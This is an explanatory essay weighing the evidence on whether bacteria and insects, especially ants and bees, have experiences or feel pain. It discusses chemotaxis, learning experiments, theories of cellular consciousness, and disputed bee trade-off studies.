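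Dicks, Pohl and Botha (2026), in *Bacterial Sentience Is Determined by the Stochastic, Chaotic, and Deterministic Behavior*, define a bacterium as sentient if it can respond to stimuli, and to reactions inside itself, by passing on signals that turn genes on or off. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has about 10,000 receptors for chemicals, so on this definition it is always sentient. Hardly anyone would deny that it is sentient in this sense, but this sense is not phenomenal experience. The plastic-shelled capsules that switched on a fluorescent gene when enough of them were present nearly meet the same definition.

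Dicks and colleagues also say that bacteria "are conscious", but warn that nobody can compare this consciousness with that of animals with a central nervous system. That makes the claim hard to interpret, because the only consciousness we know directly is our own, and we are such animals. Much of their evidence concerns random and chaotic movement inside the cell, which influences the activity of genes. This shows that a bacterium is less predictable than a simple circuit diagram suggests, but unpredictability alone is not evidence of consciousness, since a rolling die is unpredictable too.

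### How *E. coli* finds food

Chemotaxis, the ability to move towards some chemicals and away from others, is the best test case for whether simple mechanisms can produce apparently intelligent behaviour. Biologists understand it in great detail in *E. coli*, and it involves the sensing, memory and navigation that Reber and colleagues emphasise.

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that the cell is too small to compare the concentration of food at its front and back, so it compares concentrations over time. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, the cell swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then swims again. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is higher than it was a few seconds earlier, the cell delays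 its next tumble.

Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, describe how this works:

1. Receptors in the cell membrane control an enzyme called CheA. When little of the attractive chemical is present, CheA is active and attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY.
2. CheY with phosphate attached binds to the motors that turn the flagella. The motors switch from anticlockwise to clockwise, the bundle of flagella falls apart, and the cell tumbles.
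3. When the attractive chemical binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Another enzyme, CheZ, quickly strips the phosphate from CheY. The cell tumbles less often, so it keeps going in a direction that is improving.
4. Two slower enzymes then adjust the receptors. CheR adds methyl groups, which make the receptors more active, and CheB removes them. This cancels the effect of the attractive chemical, and the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate even if the chemical is still there.

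The short-term memory comes from the delay in the fourth step. A simplified model shows how. Let *L* be the logarithm of the chemical's concentration, since *E. coli* responds to relative changes, and let *m* be the adjustment from the methyl groups. The activity of CheA, *a*, is then

**a = a₀ − g(L − m), with dm/dt = (L − m)/τ**

where *a₀* is the usual activity, *g* is the sensitivity of the receptors, and *τ* is the time that the methyl groups take to catch up. If the concentration stays the same, *m* catches up with *L* and the activity returns to *a₀*. If *L* rises steadily, *m* follows behind, and always equals the value that *L* had *τ* seconds earlier. With *τ* at 3 seconds, the cell is in effect subtracting the concentration of three seconds ago from the present one. If the concentration is rising by 10% a second, the difference is about 0.29, so CheA is less active than usual and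 the cell keeps swimming.

The cell can approach food without choosing a direction. Suppose it can move only left or right, and each tumble points it either way at random. In this invented example, runs towards food last 1.5 seconds, runs away from it last 1 second, and each tumble takes 0.1 seconds. On average, two runs and two tumbles take 2.7 seconds and bring the cell closer to the food by the distance it swims in half a second. It therefore approaches at a little under a fifth of its swimming speed.

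Robinson and colleagues argue that a few reactions account for the whole process, leaving no room for consciousness or voluntary decisions. When genetically identical cells behave differently, the cause is chance variation in how much of each protein they contain. In *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Michael Woodruff makes the more careful claim that sentience does not help explain the behaviour. If someone already knows about the receptors, enzymes and motors, adding that the cell feels attracted to the food does not help them predict where it will swim.

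Kargeti and colleagues also found that *E. coli* could evolve to navigate without this memory. They deleted the gene for CheR, which left the bacteria unable to spread through soft agar, a jelly that cells cross by following food. They then selected the cells that spread furthest in each of 30 rounds lasting up to 16 hours. The evolved strains spread about half as far as normal *E. coli*. The most closely studied strain also drifted towards attractive chemicals in liquid, apparently without any short-term adjustment of its receptors. The bacteria could not make up for the loss of CheA, CheY or the receptors in the same way.

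As with the two glowing *Vibrio* species, then, much the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms.

More elaborate navigation can also have a simple explanation. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) discusses how social amoebas and human cancer cells find their way through mazes, which defenders of cell consciousness had taken as a sign of foresight. The cells break down the attractive chemical around them. This creates a gradient that extends ahead and around corners, and they only have to follow it.

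### Can bacteria learn?

Reber and colleagues say that bacteria are capable of associative learning. In Science News' *Smart microbes*, the molecular biologist Saeed Tavazoie calls the response of *E. coli* to warming the first evidence of such learning in single-celled organisms. Warming the bacteria switches on genes for living without oxygen while oxygen is still plentiful. Bacteria that an animal swallows reach its warm mouth before its low-oxygen gut, so a rise in temperature predicts a fall in oxygen.

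But the individual bacterium has not learned anything. As Robinson and colleagues explain, random mutations connected the two responses, and cells with the connection did better because warmth and low oxygen so often go together. The Scientist's *Bacteria show their smarts?* describes a computer simulation by Tavazoie's group in which networks that predict events evolved quickly in the same way. A dog learns to salivate at a bell by hearing it before meals, but an *E. coli* cell can prepare for the gut the first time it gets warm. To show associative learning, researchers would have to expose bacteria to a new pairing of stimuli and find that the same cells, without any selection, began responding to one in preparation for the other.

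There is better evidence that individual bacteria change with experience in simpler ways. A team at Carnegie Mellon University trapped single *E. coli* cells in tiny chambers and switched them between rich and poor nutrients. Sheedy's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* reports that cells that had been through fast cycles adapted to a change more quickly than those that had been through slow ones. Daughter and granddaughter cells can inherit some of this memory through proteins that their ancestor made under stress.

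The team's own abstract, *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments*, more cautiously calls this "learning-like behavior". In a power-law memory, the influence of an event fades quickly at first and then very slowly. Suppose one memory fades exponentially, as *e*⁻ᵗ, and another by a power law, as 1/(1 + *t*), with *t* in hours. After ten hours, the first retains less than 0.01% of its original strength and the second retains 9%. A cell with a power-law memory can be sensitive to how often conditions have changed as well as to the most recent change.

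These results count against the idea that bacteria respond only to present conditions. Robinson and colleagues can still say that a cell's decisions depend on its current state, because that state includes traces of its past. The experiment did not test whether bacteria could link two different signals, so it does not contradict their view that there is no convincing evidence of associative learning in bacteria.

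Even a long memory would be weak evidence of experience, because the word "memory" covers very different things. Scanlon, Shanahan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the concept of bacterial memory*, discuss memory at the genetic, epigenetic, biochemical and ecological levels. *Environment-mediated interactions cause an externalized and collective memory in bacteria* describes how bacteria changed the chemistry of their surroundings, which affected how species interacted later. This is memory in the sense that past activity left a trace in the environment, with nothing stored inside the cells.

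The evidence is stronger for some single-celled organisms that are not bacteria. *Stentor coeruleus*, which lives in ponds, contracts when jolted but stops responding after repeated jolts. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that it learns this with molecular machinery like that in human neurons. Refractor reports new evidence that *Stentor* can also learn by association. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues had already argued in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that biologists dismissed Beatrice Gelber's experiments on conditioning in *Paramecium* too quickly. Mallatt and colleagues' statement that cells are capable only of non-associative learning therefore looks less secure than it did in 2020.

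But *Stentor* is hundreds of times longer than a typical bacterium and has a far more complex cell, so its abilities are weak evidence about *E. coli*. If bacteria did learn associations, that might have a simple explanation too. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Bacteria to Behave* (2008) describes how a team led by a researcher named Fernando designed a circuit of several genes that would in theory let people condition bacteria. Ginsburg and Jablonka also consider ordinary associative learning too weak a marker of sentience.

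### Cooperation, decisions and competing states

Some arguments for bacterial sentience rely on quorum sensing or on the way bacteria choose between responses. Reber and colleagues claim that cells can collaborate only if each one "knows that it knows" and also knows that others know. Robinson and colleagues ask how a cell could know something that most large-brained mammals cannot. Quorum sensing is a good counterexample to Reber and colleagues' claim, because a cell can take part by responding to the concentration of a molecule without registering whether it came from other cells.

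In *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025) argue that converging and diverging signalling pathways in bacteria can indicate conscious decisions. In the cholera bacterium's quorum sensing, two autoinducers bind to two different receptors, and the cells switch to group behaviour only when both receptors are occupied. Other bacterial circuits also combine several signals or send one signal to many genes. Nesin and Chandrankunnel compare these circuits to the converging and diverging pathways in the human brain, which let people choose flexibly between possible movements.

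Experiments can partly settle the extent of this convergence. Robinson and colleagues say that most bacterial sensory pathways work independently, with no common decision process. But chemotaxis does combine signals. Colin and colleagues note that receptors for different chemicals sit together in clusters, which helps the cell integrate what they detect.

The larger problem is that convergence is common. A safe that opens only when two people turn their keys also combines two signals, and the spinal cord has many converging and diverging pathways whose activity people do not seem to feel. If conscious and apparently unconscious systems both have this arrangement, finding it in a bacterium barely changes the probability that the bacterium has experiences. Nesin and Chandrankunnel would need to show that the brain's pathways produce experience *because* they converge and diverge.

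Norris (2021), in *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems*, proposes a more specific link. A bacterium has far more genes and proteins than it can usefully employ at once, so an active subset determines its behaviour at any moment. This subset has to be consistent with what the cell was doing before, and its members have to work together. A cell that switched on genes for rapid growth and genes for surviving starvation at the same time would probably lose out to its competitors.

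Norris compares this to choosing an amateur football team. Last week's players are likely to play again, partly because they have already arranged to travel together, but the choice of goalkeeper affects which other players would fit in. He calls the first influence the "Next" process and the second the "Now" process, and the two compete to determine who plays. He proposes that each time a living system reaches a new active state in this way, that event *is* a quale.

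To illustrate the idea, Norris wrote a program with 100 elements, three of them active at a time. It had to learn to answer the repeating inputs 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 with the outputs 100, 99, 99, 100, 98. The task requires some memory, because the correct answer to 2 is sometimes 99 and sometimes 100. The program could learn the task when the two processes competed, but not when it added their scores.

Norris does not claim that the program had qualia, even though it had the competition, so the competition cannot be enough to produce qualia by itself. He restricts competitive coherence to systems associated with life, but leaves open the most important question, which is what life adds. The program shows that this kind of competition is useful for choosing between responses, but it gives no reason to think that the choosing feels like anything.

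In the strong version of the hypothesis, qualia also help determine which state the cell reaches, somewhat as magnetic fields can pull two wires together. This could make the hypothesis easier to test, because a model that included all of a cell's chemistry but left out qualia should then sometimes predict the wrong state.

### Does a mechanism rule out experience?

Human decisions also depend on physical mechanisms, which weakens the critics' argument from chemotaxis. Ions cross membranes, molecules bind to receptors, and random variation affects which neurons fire. Nesin and Chandrankunnel point out that flexibility in human brains can be traced to the same kind of molecular noise that critics cite in bacteria. If a complete set of equations ruled out consciousness, a complete neuroscience would show that people are unconscious too. Robinson and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean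 that the mechanism of chemotaxis rules out experience.

Woodruff's argument still holds, because the evidence for experience is different in humans and bacteria. People know that they have experiences before they learn anything about neurons, so an account of the brain has to be compatible with that fact. For bacteria, the main evidence of experience was their behaviour, and a known mechanism for that behaviour weakens the evidence, as it did for the light of *V. fischeri*.

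The behaviour of bacteria therefore barely changes the probability that they are sentient. Critics who want to say that this probability is very low also need a reason to think that experience depends on something bacteria lack.

Robinson and colleagues point to the brain, where damage to certain regions changes or removes consciousness and electrical stimulation of them causes sensations. Mallatt and colleagues add that people can lose many other cells without becoming any less conscious. This is good evidence about which cells matter to a person's experience, but weaker evidence that other cells feel nothing, because a liver cell could have experiences that never become part of the person's.

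However, that reply creates a problem for the CBC theory. If trillions of cells each have their own experiences, its proponents have to explain how some of those experiences combine into a person's single point of view. Reber has suggested that the body's cells "turned over" some of their consciousness to the nervous system while keeping their own. Mallatt and colleagues think this suggestion is probably untestable, and note that Reber himself called the framework speculative.

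Molecular similarities between bacteria and animals do not settle whether bacteria are sentient. Woodruff argues that there is no genetic continuity between sensing in bacteria and sensing in animals with nervous systems. Nesin and Chandrankunnel cite some continuity, since several types of ion channel in animal cells have bacterial origins. But similar molecules can do different jobs in bacteria and animals. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims towards GABA, which carries signals between neurons in the human brain. Robinson and colleagues explain that the bacterium uses GABA released by plant roots to find roots to infect.

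### Sensing and feeling

Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, distinguish sensing from feeling. They define sensing as detecting a stimulus and responding to it, which every cell does. Feeling requires an organism to represent what is happening inside its own body. An animal that feels hungry, for example, is representing its body's lack of food. The Damasios think that such feelings were the first conscious experiences, and that bacteria cannot have them because, without nervous systems, they cannot make maps or images of their own condition.

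They also propose how a nervous system might produce feelings. The neurons that monitor the inside of the body have little or no insulation, and molecules from the blood can reach some of them. The body's chemistry therefore acts directly on the cells that represent it, and those cells can affect the body in turn.

This answers part of Reber's complaint, since it specifies something that neurons do instead of merely requiring them. But direct contact between a sensor and the body's chemistry cannot be the decisive difference, because a bacterium's sensors are in the same cell as the rest of its chemistry. Colin and colleagues note that some substances affect chemotaxis by changing the cell's metabolism or energy state. The argument therefore depends on the maps and images. In the simplified model, the methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors track only a single number about the recent past,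 which is far less than a map of the body.

It is still unclear why feeling should require a map. The Damasios say bacteria do not *know* that they have sensed or responded to anything. But an organism might feel pain without knowing that it does, as a baby presumably does. If the Damasios' definition of consciousness includes this kind of self-knowledge, it excludes bacteria by definition, much as Dicks and colleagues' definition of sentience includes them.

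*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* says that the idea of cellular consciousness has serious problems, but that dismissing it "because it does not involve a neuron" is "not entirely convincing". Reber and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that neurons are necessary for experience. But there is very strong evidence that some brains produce experience, and no comparable evidence for single cells.

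### How did experience begin?

The neurologist Todd Feinberg offers a reply to the emergentist's dilemma. Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, argues that experience arose by ordinary biological steps, in three broad stages:

| Stage | First appeared | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | About 3.5 billion years ago | Bacteria, amoebas, *Stentor* |
| "Presentient" | About 570 million years ago | Roundworms, sea slugs |
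| Sentient | 560–520 million years ago | Vertebrates, insects, octopuses |

Animals at the third stage have roughly 100,000 neurons or more, many specialised types of neuron, and several levels of processing that influence one another. They also have maps of what their senses detect and circuits for good and bad feelings. Feinberg says that experience emerges from all these interactions without any single neuron having to feel anything, much as life emerges from molecules that are not alive.

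The stages show that experience need not have appeared in a single step, but they do not explain why a brain at the third stage feels something when a simpler one does not. Feinberg answers that experience is personal to the organism whose brain produces it, and that different circuits produce different feelings. This may explain why nobody can observe an ant's pain from outside and why pain differs from seeing red, but it does not explain why either feels like anything.

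But Reber and colleagues admit that they have the same problem. They say that the membrane, the cell's internal skeleton and the movement of molecules in and out of the cell probably produce sentience together, and they leave it to research on the origin of life to explain how the first sentient cell arose. This moves the beginning of experience back by about three billion years without explaining it. Since they deny that sand and other lifeless things are conscious, they must accept that experience once arose from matter that had none. If that could happen when chemistry became life, it is hard to see why it could not have happened when simple nervous systems became complex.

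On the CBC theory, experience had to begin only once, which is one advantage over Feinberg's account, on which it evolved separately in several groups of animals. But complex traits sometimes evolve more than once, as flight did in insects, birds and bats. Reber and colleagues reply that flight, like other evolutionary innovations, had precursors in ancient bacteria. That is true in a sense, but those precursors did not enable bacteria to fly, and the ability to sense chemicals could likewise be a precursor of experience without being experience.

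Evidence could support the CBC theory if the theory predicted some difference between cells that feel and cells that do not. At present it allows no such comparison, because it holds that every living cell feels. Researchers could disable a cell's membrane or internal skeleton to see what changed, but a cell that lost its membrane would die, and its behaviour would stop whether or not it had ever felt anything.

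## Do individual ants show signs of experience?

Some of the best evidence about ants comes from behaviour other than nest defence. Ants dig out trapped nestmates, put off eating to fetch a tool, and lay less trail pheromone when they are about to take a wrong turn. But Czaczkes (2022) points out in *Advanced cognition in ants* that most research on advanced cognition in insects has used fruit flies, honeybees and bumblebees. The main experiments on insect moods and pain have also used these insects.

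Ants, bees and wasps belong to the same order of insects, Hymenoptera, while flies belong to another. A finding in bees is therefore some evidence about ants, but weaker evidence than the same finding in ants would be. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that bees have experiences, and that the chance for ants is 80% if bees do and 5% if they don't. The overall chance for ants is then 27.5%. A bee experiment with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the chance to 63% for bees and 52% for ants, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 for ants.

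### Rescue and wound care

Some desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* rescue nestmates. In experiments that Chittka and colleagues describe, researchers tied a nylon tether around an ant's waist and trapped it under rubble. Its nestmates could not see the buried parts of its body, but they cleared rubble only from above those parts. They bit hard at the tether but pulled only gently on the ant's legs. Several helpers often worked at once, so each had to tell its own legs from those of the other helpers and the trapped ant.

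The most impressive part of the rescue is that the ants bite the nylon tether. An ant that simply tugged at anything smelling of a nestmate would pull the trapped ant's legs and ignore the nylon. The rescuers apparently distinguish the trapped body from what is trapping it, which suggests that they represent bodies in some detail. This is better evidence of experience than joining an attack, at least on theories that tie experience to modelling a body in space.

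Rescue behaviour is much weaker evidence that the rescuers feel sorry for the trapped ant. Kin selection can favour rescue for the same reason it favours nest defence, and a chemical from the trapped ant could be enough to set off the digging. Chittka and colleagues treat empathy as an open question.

In the 19th century the politician and entomologist John Lubbock got ants drunk and left them for others to find. Ants carried their drunken nestmates home but dropped strangers in a puddle. Chittka and Rossi argue that this favouritism is irrelevant to whether helping feels good. They are right, since people also favour their own families. But Lubbock's experiment doesn't show that helping feels good, because an ant needs only the colony's odour to treat the two groups differently.

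Ants of some species also lick nestmates' wounds, and Florida carpenter ants bite off a nestmate's injured leg. The ant treating the wound could be responding to its smell whether or not the injured ant feels anything, even though the treatment looks like concern for a nestmate in pain. The closest pain criterion, flexible self-protection, is about how an animal treats its *own* injury, and here the behaviour is mostly that of the ant giving treatment. Testing whether an injured ant gives up food to reach a nestmate that can treat it, or later avoids the place where it was hurt, would be more informative.

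### The mirror test

In a mirror test, experimenters mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If it then tries to remove the mark, they infer that it recognises itself. In a 2015 study, *Myrmica* ants with a blue mark on the head reportedly cleaned themselves in front of a mirror, while ants with a brown mark did not.

Chittka and colleagues find the result hard to interpret because the study lacked appropriate controls. The ants could have detected the mark without the mirror, by smelling the paint or feeling it through the hairs on their heads. The blue and brown dyes may also have smelled different, which could explain why the colour mattered. The researchers did not describe a separate period of observing the marked ants before introducing the mirror, so it is unclear how much the ants would have cleaned themselves without it.

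Painting brown over the blue mark could separate sight from smell, because it would hide the colour while leaving the blue dye on the ant. If the ants then stopped cleaning, they had probably been responding to the colour, although a thick enough layer of brown might also seal in the smell.

Passing even a well-controlled mirror test would mainly be evidence of self-recognition. Human babies fail mirror tests for more than a year, and few people conclude that they feel nothing. Failure would be even weaker evidence that an ant feels nothing, since many ants have poor eyesight and recognise one another by smell. Chittka and colleagues suggest that testing whether ants recognise their own odour would be more suitable.

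### Does an ant know when it is unsure?

On some theories, a creature is conscious only if it represents its own mental states. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, would be strong evidence of experience on those theories. Ants do several things that resemble metacognition.

Desert ants find their way home partly by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have walked. This running estimate accumulates errors as they walk. After a longer walk, they rely on it less compared with landmarks, and they search a wider area if they fail to find the nest. A navigator who knew the estimate was getting worse would behave this way, but the ants may simply use the estimated distance home as a stand-in for uncertainty. Ants that researchers confined to walking in a small pot did not start to trust the estimate less.

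The most intriguing evidence comes from the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. Czaczkes reports that workers on their way to food lay less trail pheromone if they go on to make a navigational error, even though they can't yet have found out that they are wrong. The ant could be sensing that its memory of the route is poor and therefore marking the route less strongly for others.

Czaczkes thinks it more likely that an ant switches between recalling the route and failing to recall it, and lays no pheromone when it fails. In that case, no part of the ant examines its memory. The ant might instead detect that it is walking less straight than usual.

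Honeybees opted out of hard visual tests more often than easy ones, and did better as a result. Here too, they may have judged that they were unsure, or they may simply have learned one response for each clear case and a third, leaving, for the patterns in between. Czaczkes concludes that there is no incontrovertible evidence of metacognition in any insect. He adds that consistent results from several unrelated tasks would shift the burden of proof, because each simple explanation accounts for only one or two of them.

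### Tools and rewards

Some ants use tools. When workers of *Aphaenogaster subterranea* find liquid food, they may drop bits of soil or leaf into it, and they or their nestmates later carry the soaked pieces home. To do this, a worker has to stop drinking, remember where the food is and find something absorbent. About 8% of active foragers do it, typically the bolder and more exploratory ones. The ants will also use pieces of sponge, which they never encounter in nature, and tear them to a convenient size.

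This could be simple planning, in which the ant represents both its goal and the steps towards it. As Czaczkes says, it could also come from a few rules, such as "if you find liquid, remember the place and search for a tool" and "if you find a tool, go back". Following these rules would require memory but no representation of the goal.

Black garden ants will also pass up acceptable food to reach better food that they know is further away. They are trading one reward against another, or against the effort of walking. This involves nothing painful, so it does not meet the trade-off criterion for pain.

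Ants seem limited in what they can learn from punishment. Some *Pogonomyrmex* ants could not learn to avoid it by staying in a safe zone. Pain would have given them a good reason to learn, so this failure counts slightly against pain in those ants. But they may have felt the punishment and been unable to suppress the urge to explore. Other ants form a lasting aversion after a single bad experience.

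Researchers have also tried to separate how much an ant *likes* a reward from how much it *wants* it. *Bundling and segregation affect pheromone deposition, but not choice, in an ant* reports that presenting rewards or costs all at once or in several parts changed how much pheromone the ants laid but not which option they chose. The pheromone could be read as a measure of liking and the choice as a measure of wanting. The researchers toned this interpretation down after a reviewer objected, conceding that they could not be certain what was happening "in the ant's mind". They proposed instead that ants form separate memories of the quality of the food and the length of the path. That seems the better explanation until someone finds a result it cannot explain.

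### Moods in bees, flies and crickets

Psychologists test animals for moods using ambiguous signals. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear, and so do rats in poor living conditions. The bee version works as follows:

1. A bumblebee learns that a blue target on the left of a wall holds sugar water and a green one on the right does not. It soon flies straight to blue and hesitates at green.
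2. Some bees get a surprise, a 5-microlitre drop of sugar solution, just before the test.
3. All the bees then face a turquoise target in the middle, which they have never seen.

The bees that got the surprise reached the turquoise target sooner. The effect depended on dopamine, a signalling molecule involved in reward in humans. In related experiments, bees that had just been through a simulated predator attack responded more warily to ambiguous signals.

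The main rival explanation is that a drop of sugar makes a bee more motivated to forage, so it flies faster towards anything that might be food. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this replaces one emotion-related explanation with another. But a bee's motivation to feed could be just a brain state that makes feeding more likely, and such a state need not feel like anything.

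In 2024, Olga Procenko, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda gave physically stressed bees a test that required an active choice, so that slowness or reluctance would not automatically count as pessimism. The stressed bees behaved as though they expected less reward. According to Chittka and colleagues, the researchers directly compared three explanations, mood-like bias, motivation and changes in attention, and found mood-like bias the most likely.

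This makes it fairly likely that stress changes what a bee expects, but it leaves open whether the bee feels bad. An animal that has just been attacked has some reason to expect less from its surroundings, and it could lower its expectations without feeling bad. Still, bad moods also lower people's expectations, and the bee's state after one event affects its judgement about something else. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably higher than for ordinary learning.

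Evidence from crickets bears on Forel's defeated ants. Male crickets that repeatedly lose fights enter a lasting depression-like state, and drugs that act on the serotonin system make them more resilient. Chittka and colleagues accept that headless cockroaches can show learned helplessness, but doubt that antidepressants would relieve it in an animal whose brain was disconnected. If they are right, the drug's effect could distinguish a brain state from a local reflex. Testing this would be useful, because serotonin also acts outside the brain and the prediction could be wrong.

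Male fruit flies drank more alcohol when researchers kept them from mating. This links a lack of mating to drinking more alcohol, but it does not show that the flies felt sad. Ants may not share the link, because worker ants do not normally mate.

### Do bumblebees play?

When researchers put small coloured balls in an arena near a nest, bumblebees rolled them about for long periods without a sugar reward. They went out of their way to return and roll them again. Young bees rolled the balls more than older ones did, just as the young of many vertebrates play more than adults.

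The bees seem to find ball-rolling rewarding in itself, in the sense that they repeat it without any external reward. Chittka and colleagues argue against the most obvious alternative, that the bees were looking for food, because bees probe an empty flower only a few times before giving up, whereas ball-rolling increased over time.

The fact that bees roll balls doesn't show that they enjoy it. Ireland reports the sceptics' view that nobody knows why the bees do it, let alone how it feels. Natural selection could have given young bees a drive to handle objects because the practice later helps them with complicated flowers. Bees might then roll balls without enjoying it, but this explanation doesn't rule out enjoyment, since human children have such a drive too and enjoy acting on it.

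Czaczkes' review includes nothing comparable for ants. Ant foragers walk instead of handling flowers in flight, so even if bumblebees play, it would be risky to assume that ants do.

### Heat against sugar

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) is the closest experimenters have come to testing whether a hymenopteran weighs pain against reward. The researchers let bees one at a time into an arena with two pairs of feeders, each pair a different colour. The first pair always held 40% sugar solution, and the second held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. All the feeders started at room temperature, then the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful.

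When all four feeders held 40% sugar solution, heating two of them reduced their share of the bees' feeding from about 50% to 30%. The bees tolerated the heat more when the cool feeders held weaker solution. They also seemed to choose feeders by remembering what the colours or positions meant. Bees cannot detect the sugar without tasting it, yet the average number of times they landed on a feeder without feeding fell from 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last. A simple reflex at the feet or mouthparts is therefore an unlikely explanation.

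Read and Nityananda, who had found the pessimism-like bias in stressed bees, challenged the study in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*. Their first point was about what would count as a meaningful trade-off. Suppose a bee gives each feeder a score equal to the value of its sugar minus a fixed penalty for heat, and usually picks the higher score. It will visit the hot feeders less as the alternative gets sweeter, but a microbe drawn to sugar and repelled by heat could do the same. A more demanding sign is an *interaction*, which here means that the effect of the heat itself changes with the sugar on offer. The original study had reported one, with a P value of 0.039. (If there were no real interaction, a result at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time.)

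Second, they argued that the interaction was not real. When they re-analysed the data, they found no support for the original conclusion. The result depended on which bees they included and on whether the statistical model allowed bees to differ in how strongly they reacted to heat.

In their reply, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*, said that the critics had tested the wrong model. They corrected their own P value to 0.033 and reported how it held up:

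| Bees in the analysis | P value for the interaction |
|---|---|
| The 32 that met the inclusion rule | 0.033 |
| All 41 | 0.037 |
| Without one influential bee | 0.041 |

They also showed that a model that let individual bees differ in their reactions to heat fitted the data much better. This seems right, because the bees did differ a great deal. But the critics Read and Nityananda (2026) maintained in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception* that the case for such trade-offs had not been made.

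The interaction is only just significant even on the original team's figures, and it changed direction in the critics' simpler model. A result this sensitive to the choice of model needs to be repeated with many more bees, preferably in another laboratory. The team also ran a separate memory test in which all the feeders were cool and held only water. The bees' choices did not differ significantly from their earlier ones, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

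The evidence is stronger for the more modest finding that bees avoid harmful heat, tolerate more of it when the alternative is poor, and use learned cues to do so. This slightly raises the probability that they feel pain. It does not show that they compare everything on one scale; testing that would require at least a third thing that they value. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch propose using critiques of such experiments to improve the test. The dispute has at least clarified what a better test should measure.

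### How ants scored for pain

In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the eight pain criteria to six orders of insects. Adult ants, bees and wasps, assessed as a group, met four criteria, which counts as "substantial evidence" under the framework. Flies and cockroaches met six, while butterflies and crickets met three.

Much of the ants' score probably comes from studies of bees. In a summary of the review, Barrett, Chittka and colleagues say that most of the data within an order came from only one or two species. Scientists have looked for signs of pain in honeybees and bumblebees far more than in ants, so the score does not mean that someone tested ants and found all four signs.

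The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but for many combinations of insect and criterion there was too little evidence to say either way. Evidence was especially scarce for the eighth criterion, seeking out pain relief when injured. According to Ireland, no study has conclusively shown that injured insects choose painkillers, and in some studies insects avoided them, possibly because they taste bitter.

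The review gives one solid reason to consider ants stronger candidates for experience than simpler animals. All adult insects have brain regions that combine information from different senses. The entomologist Meghan Barrett, one of the reviewers, contrasts this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which seems to lack such regions. Scientists have mapped all 302 of its nerve cells, so they are unlikely to have simply missed them.

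Evidence has continued to accumulate since 2022, including a 2024 paper by the team that ran the heat-and-sugar study. It reported that bumblebees protect themselves after a harmful stimulus, which bears on the sixth criterion. If the finding holds up, it would strengthen the case for bees directly and for ants only by extension.

### Can an insect brain produce pain?

The biologist Shelley Adamo argues that insects probably do not feel pain. In humans, pain depends on a network that connects brain regions involved in emotion, memory and self-awareness. Insects process damage signals mainly in two higher brain areas, the mushroom bodies and the central complex. In 2019 Adamo found little evidence that a coordinated network connects these two areas. Insects also have nothing comparable to the amygdala, which helps organise emotional responses to pain in humans.

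The first part of this argument now looks weaker. Ireland reports that the map of the fruit fly's brain shows connections between regions that process harmful stimuli, though connections alone don't amount to a pain network. One could also object to requiring an amygdala, since a different structure might do the same job. Chittka and colleagues cite a proposal that connections between neurons in the fly's mushroom bodies play a similar part in learning about danger. Adamo accepts that insects could have "a modest pain experience" from a less integrated circuit.

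Brian Key and colleagues make the stronger claim that fly brains lack the layers of prediction that feeling requires. This claim depends on their theory of what feeling requires, and the same theory would support the view that flies feel pain if the missing circuit were found in fruit flies.

Another argument is that insects do not need pain. In *Do insects feel pain?*, Adamo says that robots show more human "pain-like" behaviour than insects. If engineers can build a machine that avoids damage, learns from it and limps, the same behaviour in an insect is not enough to show that it feels pain.

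Chittka and colleagues give three replies. The first is that the argument applies equally to mice, since someone could build a robot mouse. The second is that evolution and engineering reach their results by different routes, so a face-recognition program that sees nothing is no evidence that people recognise faces without seeing them. These two replies are good, and they mean the robot shows only that the behaviour does not strictly require pain, not that insects do it without pain.

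Their third reply is that if insects can learn, set priorities and avoid danger without consciousness, it is hard to say what consciousness is for in humans. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks human feelings evolved to do those things. But feeling could be one way of doing them, which evolved in some animals and not in others. Or human feelings might support something more demanding, such as long-term planning.

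An older argument against insect pain relies on how insects behave when badly hurt. In a 1984 review, Craig Eisemann and colleagues noted that ants walk on broken legs and that male mantises go on mating while the female eats them. They also said that insects had no nociceptors. Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* explains that later research has disproved this claim.

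These observations are weaker evidence than they seem. Barrett argues that people notice and report such cases because they are unusual, and that many more studies show insects becoming less active after an injury. An ant has six legs and weighs a few milligrams, so it may also be able to put weight on a broken leg when a person could not. Gibbons and Sarlak (2020), in *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates*, add that the mantis might be suppressing either the damage signal or its response to that signal. Staying active after an injury does not rule out pain, since people sometimes finish a race on a broken bone and are usually in pain by the end.

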